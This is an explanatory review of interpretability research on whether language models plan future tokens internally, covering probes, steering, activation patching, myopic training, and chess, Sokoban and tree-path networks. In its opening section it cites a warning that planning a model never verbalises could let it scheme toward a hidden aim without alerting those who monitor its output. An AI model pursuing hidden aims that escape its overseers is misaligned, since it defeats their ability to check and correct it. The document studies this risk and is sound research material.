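# Evidence for forward planning of future tokens inside language models

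## What planning means in a language model, and how it is tested

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, one is added to the text, and the process repeats. Forward planning means that the model forms, early in the text, an internal representation of something that appears only later. For example, a model completing a poem might represent the closing rhyme before writing any of the line, or it might find the rhyme only when it reaches the end. The finished poem can look the same either way, so researchers test for planning by reading and altering the numbers inside the network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

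Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that planning a model never puts into words could let it scheme, or work towards a hidden aim, without alerting whoever monitors its output. "Planning" covers several different claims about a network, some much easier to establish than others.

### How a transformer carries information forward

The models discussed here are transformers, the network design behind nearly all current AI assistants. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce the subject. The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:", then the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", then a line break. One completion is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

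Software first cuts the prompt into tokens and gives each a position in the sequence. "Grab", "it" and the line break all have positions of their own (some models fuse the comma at the end of the line with the break). The network turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector at one position after one layer is an activation. Each layer adds two things to it, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as a simple sum:

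h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ − 1) + a(i, ℓ) + f(i, ℓ)

Here h(i, ℓ) is the activation at position i after layer ℓ, a(i, ℓ) is the contribution of attention, and f(i, ℓ) is the contribution of a feed-forward block, a small network that transforms the vector. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so researchers call the running total at a position its residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. One complete run of this process is a forward pass.

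Attention matters most for planning because it is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. Each layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at every position it can read. Positions whose keys match the query well get large weights, and the head adds to the current position a weighted mix of information from the positions it reads. A head at "starving" can therefore fetch information from "grab it", most of a line earlier. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that heads read the states at the current position and all earlier ones, but never later ones, while feed-forward blocks process each position separately.

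A position takes in nothing from later positions, so its activations don't change as the model writes more. The activations at the line break are the same after six more words as they were when the prompt ended, and most software stores them for reuse. Every later forward pass can read them layer by layer. A head in layer 20, for example, reads the residual stream as layer 19 left it at each earlier position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares these streams to an addressable memory, with heads writing to some parts and reading from others.

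At the line break, the network's immediate task is to give probabilities for the first word of the new line, "His". The activation used for that prediction could also hold information about "rabbit" for later positions to use, so a plan could be stored there. This activation can affect the end of the line in two ways. Attention heads at "starving" may read it directly, or it may influence the choice of "His", "hunger" and "like", which may then make "rabbit" the natural ending.

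### Planning and improvisation on one couplet

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses the same couplet to distinguish two ways a model can produce a rhyme. A model that improvises chooses each token from the text so far, and the rhyme affects only the choice at the final position. After "His hunger was like a starving", it has to produce a word that fits the phrase and rhymes with "grab it". It can work out both requirements at that point because "grab it" is still in the context. A model that plans represents "rabbit" from the start, and that representation helps select the words leading to it.

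A model that improvises a line of verse can reach the end with no rhyming word that makes sense. But English has many rhymes and odd phrasing is acceptable in verse, so improvising may still produce good rhymes fairly often. A good rhyme is therefore weak evidence of planning. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) calls the general principle behavioural underdetermination, meaning that a correct choice does not by itself identify the process that produced it.

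A network might also be in an intermediate state, representing only the sound that the line must end on, or two candidate words at once. A representation of a whole rhyme family (a set of words that rhyme with one another) is a looser plan than a representation of "rabbit". It constrains the last word but doesn't specify an animal, so it would do little to make the model write "starving".

### Three claims of rising strength

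The weakest claim is that someone can decode later text from an earlier activation. Given only the vector at the line break, an outside observer can predict "rabbit", or at least the rhyme, better than chance. This means only that the vector contains information about the later text. Hanna and Ameisen use two imagined models to argue that this needn't be planning, one that always writes the same token and another that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could read many future tokens off the activations of either model, but neither needs to plan. In the couplet, the first line already contains the sound that the second must match, so a representation of that sound at the line break could be a record of what the model has read.

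A stronger, causal claim is that changing the earlier activation changes the later text. If researchers replace the representation of "rabbit" at the line break with one of "green", and the line then ends in "green", the activation influenced the outcome, or at least can influence it. The position of the change matters a great deal. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) separates three claims that a single striking demonstration tends to combine: that an intervention works at only one position, that this position is the line break before the new line, and that features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. (A feature is a direction or learned unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable concept.) If the intervention works only at the token just before the rhyme, improvisation is enough to explain the result, because adding a "rabbit" vector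 there would raise the probability of "rabbit" as the next word even in a model that doesn't plan.

The strongest claim is that the represented word also shapes the words before it. For example, a line that will end in "rabbit" can lead up to it with "like a starving", but a line that will end in "habit" needs different words, perhaps "Raiding the garden became a". Hanna and Ameisen show that a representation can cause the later word without shaping the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. But the model would very probably have written "is" anyway, since predicting it doesn't require knowing the capital.

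This last claim is closest to what people ordinarily mean by planning, which involves choosing steps for the result they lead to. It falls short of full goal-directedness, which would also require the model to adjust its steps when something blocks them.

### What the published definitions require

The literature uses overlapping words for these claims, and the same word can refer to claims of different strength. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as the creation, at earlier positions, of representations that encode properties of one or more "goal tokens" at later positions. This definition requires only that the representations encode this information, not that the model uses it. The paper defines backward planning as the use of those representations in generating the tokens in between. Planning is implicit if the representations are in the hidden activations and explicit if the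 model writes them out, as when it drafts an outline first. Planning is successful, by the paper's definition, if the representations play a causal role in producing the goal tokens and the intermediate tokens make the goal tokens more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning causally. Given an input of n tokens, they require the model to have a representation that meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to write a specific token or concept at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, which excludes the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to write a context that "licenses" the planned token, meaning one in which that token belongs. By this definition, a model that controlled its rhyme from the line break but wrote an unsuitable lead-up would plan forward but not backward.

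In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) define two terms for locating planning in a model. A position and layer contain a "planning-compatible" representation if a classifier can decode the coming rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. A "causally active planning site" is a position and layer that pass a harder test, in which replacing the activation there with one from a run heading for a different rhyme must substantially redirect the output to that rhyme. These terms closely match the decoding claim and the causal claim, respectively. Neither definition covers the words between the site and the rhyme, so a causally active site need not involve any backward planning.

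Nainani and colleagues test individual features for planning, which requires two properties. The feature must encode a future token, meaning that the token is among those whose probability the feature most directly raises. It must also have "precursor influence", meaning that subtracting it at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between there and the planned one, and removes the planned token from the output. The requirement that the next token change is strict, since a representation of "rabbit" whose removal left "His" in place would not count as planning at that step. The test is more lenient about the words in between, where any change counts, whether or not the original words led toward the planned token. Cases are labeled "can't say" if the feature's word already appears in the prompt, since the model may just be copying it, or if the intervention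 reduces the output to nonsense.

Checking whether the intermediate words suit the planned word requires a separate test, and two designs exist. Maar and colleagues take a finished couplet, remove the first line so that nothing indicates a rhyme, then delete the last word of the second line and let the model supply it again. If the model completes "His hunger was like a starving" with a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance would predict, the rest of the line was leading towards that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen compare the intermediate words from an ordinary run with those from a run they have pushed towards a new rhyme, and check which make it easier for the model to reach the new rhyme.

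### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations. Probes are usually linear, computing probabilities ŷ = softmax(Wh + b) from an activation h with a learned matrix W and vector b. To probe for planning in couplets, researchers let a model complete many first lines, store the activation at each line break, label it with the rhyme word the model went on to write, and fit W and b to most of the examples. Accuracy on the remaining examples shows how much information about the rhyme word a linear probe can extract at the line break. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this does not show that the network uses the information. Ma and Rui note that in verse, attention heads at the line break may copy the sound of the first line's rhyme word without any later computation using it. To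 help interpret a probe's accuracy, researchers can compare the line break with other positions, run the same probe on ordinary prose, or retrain it on random labels to measure how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's capacity to fit patterns. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because, as Sion points out, the failure applies only to that probe on that set of examples.

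### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation while the model is writing. To build the vector, Maar and colleagues take the mean activation at a given position over many first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the mean at the same position over lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiply the difference by 1.5. Adding this vector at a single token, either the line break or the last word before it, should shift the second line's rhyme from "sick" towards "pain". Other experimenters suppress the feature for one planned word and inject the feature for another. They sometimes choose the features using an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt.

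If the rhyme changes as predicted, the activation at that point can influence text several words away, which a probe could not establish. Maar and colleagues also argue that the effect would be predictable only if a planning representation already existed at that position. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because later heads might respond to a strong rhyme signal at the line break even if they normally took the rhyme from "grab it" and ignored the break. Barez and colleagues similarly note that steering vectors can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected result through a pathway the model does not normally use. The experimenter must also choose the vector's strength, since a vector that is too weak has no effect and one that is too strong produces gibberish.

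### Activation patching

Patching replaces the invented vector with a real activation from another run. Suppose the first run has a line ending in "grab it" and the second has a line ending in "fright". The experimenter saves the second run's activation at the line break after a certain layer, puts it in the same place in the first run, and lets the rest of the computation continue normally. Barez and colleagues write the effect as M(original run) − M(patched run), where M is any score for the output. For couplets, the natural score is how often the next line ends in "night", "light" or another word that rhymes with "fright". Ma and Rui look for planning sites by repeating the swap at each layer and position to see where it changes the rhyme.

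An activation patched in from another prompt carries that line's subject and mood as well as its rhyme, so the two prompts should differ in little besides rhyme. Negative results can also be misleading. A patch at the line break leaves the activations at "grab it" unchanged one or two positions earlier. If later attention heads can read the rhyme from either place, replacing one copy may change nothing, even though the model normally uses that copy. Because the score measures only the last word, patching can support the causal claim, but the strongest claim, that the plan also shapes the words leading up to the rhyme, remains open until someone examines the words in the middle of the line.

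## Why training on the next word can produce preparation for later words

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a large body of existing text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong guess produces a high loss. The loss has no separate term for how the line will end, but the right probability for the next word often depends on that ending. Training also adjusts the computation at each position in response to errors at later positions.

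### The sum over possible endings

Suppose the second line of the carrot couplet has reached "His hunger was", and only two endings are possible, "rabbit" and "habit". The probability of any next word is then a sum over the endings:

P(next) = Σ P(next | ending) × P(ending)

In an invented example, a line ends in "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and in "habit" with probability 0.4. The word "like" has probability 0.5 if the line will end in "rabbit" but only 0.05 if it will end in "habit", so its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.32. If "habit" were the only possible ending, the probability of "like" would drop to 0.05. Writing "like" also changes the probability of each ending. Lines that end in "rabbit" contribute 0.30 of the 0.32, so once the model has written "like", the probability of "rabbit" rises from 0.6 to 0.30 / 0.32, or about 0.94.

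The sum holds for any text, however a network arrives at its probabilities. One network might represent both endings and weigh them, while another might only have learned that "like" follows "hunger was" about a third of the time in light verse. Suppressing "rabbit" would lower the probability of "like" in the first network but not in the second. The first network can behave this way without any preference for rabbits, because weighing the endings helps it predict the next word.

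Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out the general case, with every possible continuation in place of two endings. They start with a probability for each complete response. Adding up the responses that share an opening gives the probability of that opening. Dividing the total for the opening plus one more token by the total for the opening alone gives the probability of that token. They also show that the score behind a next-token probability splits into two parts:

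q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

Here s is the text so far, y is a candidate token, r is the token's immediate score, and V is one number summarising the scores of everything that could follow y. This is a form of the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to rate a move by the positions it leads to. The values that an exact next-token predictor assigns to candidate tokens therefore take account of what could follow them. The result applies to unrestricted functions, in effect a table with an entry for every possible text. A transformer has to approximate that table with a fixed number of layers, and the equation does not require it to represent "rabbit" separately.

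Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, ask how much of this look-ahead a network of limited size can acquire. The log probability of a document is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so minimising next-token loss is the same as maximising the probability of whole documents. Their theorem concerns recurrent networks, an older design that carries a running memory from token to token. If training finds the lowest next-token loss available at a suitable network size, no test program below a given size can reliably tell the network's next k tokens from real ones. The network size needed grows polynomially with k and does not depend on the length of the document. In the proof, anyone with such a test program could use it to reweight the network's continuations and lower its next-token loss, which is impossible if the loss is already as low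 as it can go.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, is not guaranteed to find that lowest loss. Some sums are also too hard to compute. Cao and Vempala give the example prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that can write the text in any order can pick two primes, multiply them and fill in the product. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the number before it writes the first digit of the answer, and it will fail if the number is large enough.

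### How later errors change earlier activations

Gradient descent works out, for each parameter, how the total loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and then moves it in the direction that lowers the loss. The total is a sum over positions. The loss at "rabbit" depends on the activations at "starving" and, through attention, on the activations at the line break. If the model gives "rabbit" too little probability, part of the correction applies to the computation at the line break. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the full gradient as

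∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ stands for the parameters as the network uses them at position i. (The parameters are the same everywhere, and the subscript only tracks where they had their effect.) Terms with j equal to i improve the prediction made at that position. Terms with j greater than i favour activations at position i that help later predictions, whether or not they help with the next token. An activation at the line break can therefore become better at supporting "rabbit" without becoming any better at predicting "His".

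A network can do only a limited amount of computation at each position, so predicting the current token can compete with preparing for later ones. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus (2023) argues that a trained model will give up some accuracy on the current token if it gains more on later ones, and that when the current token is easy to predict, most of the computation will probably go to preparation.

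### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The gradient shows that training can favour preparation, but not how much of it happens. Wu and colleagues set out to measure this, and they named two explanations for why earlier activations contain information that is useful at later positions. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position that is irrelevant to the prediction there but useful later. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best serve the current prediction happen to be the ones needed at later positions, so the network computes them even without any training pressure to prepare for later tokens.

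Wu and colleagues tested for pre-caching by training networks with the later gradients cut off, which they call myopic training. Later positions still read earlier activations through attention, but errors at later positions no longer change how the network computes those activations. Breadcrumbs can still form under this training, but pre-caching should not. The myopia gap, which is how much higher the myopic network's loss is than an ordinary network's, therefore measures how much pre-caching lowers the loss. Wu and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches a truly myopic solution if, among other conditions, the loss has a simple bowl shape. Real networks don't meet that condition, so for them the evidence has to come from the experiments.

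They first built a task that nearly requires pre-caching. At each position the network receives a random number x and the result of a coin flip that comes up heads with probability p. On tails it must output x. On heads it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. The sine of the current x is never part of the current answer. But if every position computes its own sine in the first layer, later positions only have to add up ten stored values in the second. Two-layer transformers trained normally learned to do this, and probes could read the current sine after the first layer. These transformers had losses from 0.003 to 0.096 across four values of p, while the myopic networks had losses between 0.97 and 1.26. A network that always answered zero would have a loss of 1.26. The normally trained transformers stored the sines even at p = 0.01, where any given sine has about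 a 90% chance of never being needed.

Ordinary text gave a much weaker result. Wu and colleagues trained networks of the GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Next-token focus, reading the ordinary model's earlier activations | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

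The myopia gap is 0.12, which means the ordinary model typically gave the correct token about 13% more probability than the myopic model did. Access to earlier text improves prediction far more, and the myopic model kept about 94% of that improvement. The model in the table's third row could read the ordinary model's earlier activations and use all its own computation to predict the next token. It improved on the ordinary model by only 0.02, so the ordinary model was sacrificing very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones. These figures favour the breadcrumbs explanation for a small model on everyday text.

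Wu and colleagues then trained eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each on 10 million passages, with and without the later gradients. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap widened with size, and they concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. But these runs started from checkpoints that had already been trained normally, so the myopic versions began with whatever pre-cached features the originals had, and some of the gap may come from disrupting those features. janus reports a similar trend from informal runs on models between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with almost no penalty for myopia in the smallest models and a larger one as size increased, but gives no figures and warns against treating the runs as strong evidence.

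Two smaller results in the same paper give mixed evidence of preparation for later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. Predicting a padding zero is trivial, so any useful computation at those positions must be for later tokens. With more padding, the ordinary model improved, while the myopic model's accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the ordinary model was doing some of the multiplication during the zeros, though they think longer inputs also made it harder for the myopic model to attend to the right digits. They also measured gradients throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and found that the part from immediate predictions was consistently larger than the part from later ones.

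### Later tests

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position tends to appear at others where it has no use. For example, if training makes the network good at computing likely rhyme words because this helps at the ends of lines, the same computation may also run at the line break, even if no later position uses the result.

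They repeated myopic training on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. Ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 and myopic ones 3.29. This gap of 0.76 is about six times the gap in the GPT-2 experiment, although these models were tiny. The datasets and networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result shows that small models don't always pre-cache little. Wu and colleagues had cautioned that pre-caching depends on the network and the data together. Grammar doesn't seem to account for the gap, since probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model. Pre-caching contributed to a feature representing how far into the original story a passage came, which the model had to infer because each passage started at a random point.

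Retraining a large model this way would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, without retraining it. They deleted one feature at one position and measured the change in the next prediction and the total change in all later ones. A high ratio of later change to immediate change suggests pre-caching. Features with very high or very low ratios were more often about code and other formal text. The researchers then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single activation. The map relied less on pre-cached features than on features with immediate effects, which is the opposite of what one would expect if pre-cached features carried the information about future tokens.

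Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that look-ahead in language models does not come from implicit planning. The evidence supports breadcrumbs, at least for average text, but it doesn't rule out planning. In the couplet, a representation of "rabbit" helps to predict "like" as the next word, so by Wu and colleagues' definition it can be both a breadcrumb and a plan. A correlation across thousands of features on general text could also miss a few that matter only in verse, where one later word constrains the line.

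### Training on several tokens at once

Developers can also train for later tokens directly. In multi-token prediction, extra output modules at each position predict tokens further ahead. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, gives the combined loss as

L = L(next) + λ × (1/K) Σₖ L(k)

where L(k) is the loss on the token k places beyond the next one, K is the number of extra predictions, and λ sets their weight. The method is now common. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it, partly because the extra predictions let a model draft several tokens at once and so generate text faster. The explicit target changes what a probe result means. If someone decodes a token two places ahead from the activations of such a model, that may simply be the skill its developers trained.

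In ordinary training, the explicit target at each position is only the next token, but gradients also arrive from later positions. *LightMTP* (2026) leaves out those gradients when it claims that ordinary training teaches information about distant tokens only as far as it helps predict the next one, a defect it proposes to fix with multi-token training. Still, the gains from adding distant targets suggest that the gradients leave some useful preparation unlearned. *LightMTP* trains the model to predict its own future activations, which improved results by up to 10 points over ordinary training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a model run several extra steps on its own activations before choosing a token, and trained those steps to match the tokens that came next in the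 text. They report large gains on mazes, Sudoku and a logical reasoning test, but some of the gain may come from the added computation rather than better foresight. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) had earlier made the case for such methods in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, using a path-finding task on which ordinary training fails.

Training on more distant targets doesn't always help. *LightMTP* cites earlier work in which multi-token training hurt models below about 3 billion parameters. Teoh offers a partial explanation, which divides the training signal for each extra prediction into two parts. One part pulls the prediction towards the one the model makes a few tokens later, after reading the words in between. The other depends on which word the text happened to use, and Teoh finds that it is mostly noise and gets noisier as models grow. Removing this second part from the training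 of the shared network improved ordinary next-token prediction at every size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A multi-token model may therefore do badly because its training signal is noisy, so its score is a poor measure of how useful planning is.

### Why prediction does not reward steering, and reinforcement learning can

Even a model with a detailed representation of the ending gains nothing in this kind of training by steering towards one that is easy to predict, because the text is already written. Whatever probability the model gives to "like", the next input is the word that the human author wrote, and the losses at later words stay the same. Suppose lines ending in "rabbit" are easier to predict than lines ending in "habit", and the model raises "like" from its true probability of 0.32 to 0.6 to make "rabbit" endings more frequent. The training text still contains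 the same number of them. The model's average loss at that position, counting only whether the next word is "like", rises from 0.63 to 0.79, because log loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the real frequency.

janus calls such training consequence-blind. The label is compatible with gradients from later losses, as a toy model by Caspar Oesterheld, in a comment on the post, makes clear. One component reads the input and builds a representation, and two others use it to make an early prediction and a later one. Training pushes the shared representation to serve both predictions, and it may sacrifice some accuracy on an easy one to do better on the other. But the early prediction is never an input to the later one, so nothing pushes the early prediction to make the later one easier. The argument weakens when the training text includes the model's own output, because then its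 choices do affect what it has to predict.

Reinforcement learning, which developers commonly apply after this first stage, works on responses that the model writes itself. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) sets out the standard arrangement. Each token is an action, and a single reward r for the whole response arrives at the end. The update is

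average of (r − b) × ∇ log P(response)

where b is a baseline, such as the usual reward. Since log P(response) is a sum over tokens, every token in a response gets the same multiplier. If couplets that open the second line with "His hunger was like" tend to earn more than the baseline, "like" becomes more probable, even if the reward depended only on the last word. The model could learn this as a habit of phrasing, without representing "rabbit" at that point.

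Such training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Blondel and colleagues show that, with a penalty weight of 1, the best possible result gives each response a new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward). In the invented example, if lines ending in "rabbit" earn a reward of 1 and lines ending in "habit" earn 0, the probability of "rabbit" rises from 0.6 to about 0.80. Summing over the endings, the probability of "like" rises from 0.32 to about 0.41 (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20), although the reward took no account of "like". The new probability is a worse forecast of what a human author would write next. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) report in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that reinforcement learning on checkable answers does the same kind of damage in practice, making a model's probabilities less well calibrated.

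## Networks trained on games and puzzles, where the correct plan is known

A chess puzzle with one winning line, or a tree with one path to a given node, has a correct sequence of future moves that a separate program can compute. Researchers looking for a plan inside a network can check what they find against that sequence, which they can't do for a line of verse because it has no single correct ending. They can also pick problems in which the first move is right only because of what follows it, whereas "His" is a reasonable first word for a line of verse with almost any ending.

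### Future moves in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out many lines of play. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In a single forward pass, the network takes a board and gives a probability for every legal move. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its positions are the 64 squares of the board instead of tokens, and its attention heads can read every square.

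In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only option is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move counting both sides. From 900,000 such puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of Leela did not, because puzzles the weaker network can solve may need only simple pattern rules.

For activation patching, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each board, choosing changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then patched one square at one layer at a time. Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands,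 the largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged 0.55, enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

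Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to identify the third move's landing square when given the first's. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, against 15% for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. Most of the information therefore came from what Leela had learned rather than the probe's capacity. The 92% applies only to hard puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, so it doesn't show how often Leela represents future moves in ordinary play.

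These results support the strong claim that a representation of a later move helps determine an earlier one. But Leela starts afresh from each new board, so it never plays the third move in the same run as the first. The experiment therefore can't show a model storing a plan at one point in a text and retrieving it later. This version of Leela also learned by imitating the results of an earlier model's search, so look-ahead had already shaped its training targets.

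Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about boards up to seven moves ahead and represent several alternative lines, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reran the original analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concludes that learned priors override look-ahead, so a network can represent a winning line and still play another move.

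### Routes in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. The network outputs moves and is not a language model. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, without giving it a simulator for trying out moves. Each of its three layers holds a separate vector for every square of the board and updates it three times before each move.

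The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from a square's vector, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The correct labels came from what the agent went on to do. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself, which is evidence that the network itself had predicted the moves.

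The probes' readings, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the paper's examples, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and some changed when they turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra updates, the readings became more accurate.

The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and added a direction vector at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% when they used random vectors of similar size. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors. These changes affected whole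 sequences of moves, but the researchers reapplied the "never" vectors at every step, so the test doesn't show that an altered plan would have lasted without repeated intervention.

The Sokoban agent learned by reinforcement, so the result is closer to what might happen in a language model's later training than in pretraining.

### Backward chaining in a small transformer

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a network much closer to a language model. It reads tokens from left to right and learned by predicting the next one, but it has only six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt lists the edges of a 16-node tree in random order, then a goal node and the root, and the network has to write the path from root to goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7%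 of 15,000 new trees.

Going down from the root, a path can fork at every node. Going up from the goal, it can't, because each node has only one parent. For this reason, as *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, finding the path down requires finding the path up first. Suppose a tree contains the edges 7→3, 7→5, 3→9, 3→14 and 9→12, the root is 7 and the goal is 12. The network has to write 3, and it works this out as follows:

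1. In layer 1, attention copies the first node of each edge to the position of the second. The position of "12" in the edge 9→12 now holds both numbers. The network also copies the goal, 12, to the last position in the prompt, where it will predict the next token.
2. In layer 2, the head at the last position looks for the edge that ends in 12 and fetches its first node, 9.
3. In layer 3, the head looks for the edge that ends in 9 and fetches 3.
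4. In layer 4, it looks for the edge that ends in 3 and fetches 7, the current node. The path is now complete, and the next node on it is 3.

This is backward chaining, which starts from the goal and works out what must come before it. The first layer only prepares the edges, so a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges in one forward pass, or five edges here.

Probes confirmed the first step. Before layer 1, a probe could barely identify an edge from the activation at its second node's position (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect), but after layer 1 the score was 1.00. To test the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of patching that checks what an activation represents as well as whether it matters. If the head in layer 3 writes only the node two edges above the goal, then replacing its output with its output from a completely different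 tree should not hurt performance, provided the same node is two edges above the goal in both trees. They made such swaps for each head, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, using spare token positions as working memory, and joins the pieces at the last position. As a fallback, it checks whether the current node's children are dead ends. Swapping the outputs of the last two heads on these longer paths led to confident wrong answers, so those heads are not doing only backward chaining there. A network can also get past the limit by writing out intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* studies single-layer transformers that write the path from goal to root and then reverse it.

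When the network writes 3, it already represents 9, a token it will write later, and has used it to choose 3. This is backward planning in the sense relevant to the couplet, but the starting point is easier because the prompt supplies the goal and every node on the path, while a model writing verse has to come up with "rabbit" itself.

### How far ahead, and along how many branches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared how far ahead the same kind of network prepares on different tasks. They trained models of the GPT-3 Small design, and avoided ordinary probes because a probe may learn to work out an answer that the network never represents. Instead, they trained a compression network to replace all the activations over the prompt, apart from the last layer's, with one of 256 codes. A second compression network replaced the final activation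 behind each generated token with one of 64 codes. They then measured the mutual information between the two codes:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often prompt code a occurs together with later code b, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. The measure is zero if the codes are unrelated, and one bit if the prompt code and later code each have two equally common values that always match. Because the compression discards so much detail (in one task, about 590,000 numbers become a single code), Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within a task and don't treat them as an absolute score for planning.

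The first task was to continue sequences generated by an artificial grammar. The prompt's code carried the most information about the first generated token, and about a fifth as much about the token ten positions later. Local rules largely determine which token can come next in this grammar, so preparing for distant tokens would help little.

In the second task, the prompt lists the edges of a graph, and the model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. The first step is correct only if the rest of the path reaches the goal, and a node's number means nothing apart from its edges. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the prompt's code carried more information about the second than about the first, so the information did not fade steadily along the path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backward from the goal. But their graphs make the second node easier to identify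 in any case, because node 2 has only two neighbours, both on correct paths, while node 1 has at least four. A model could narrow down the second node just by finding the edges that contain 2.

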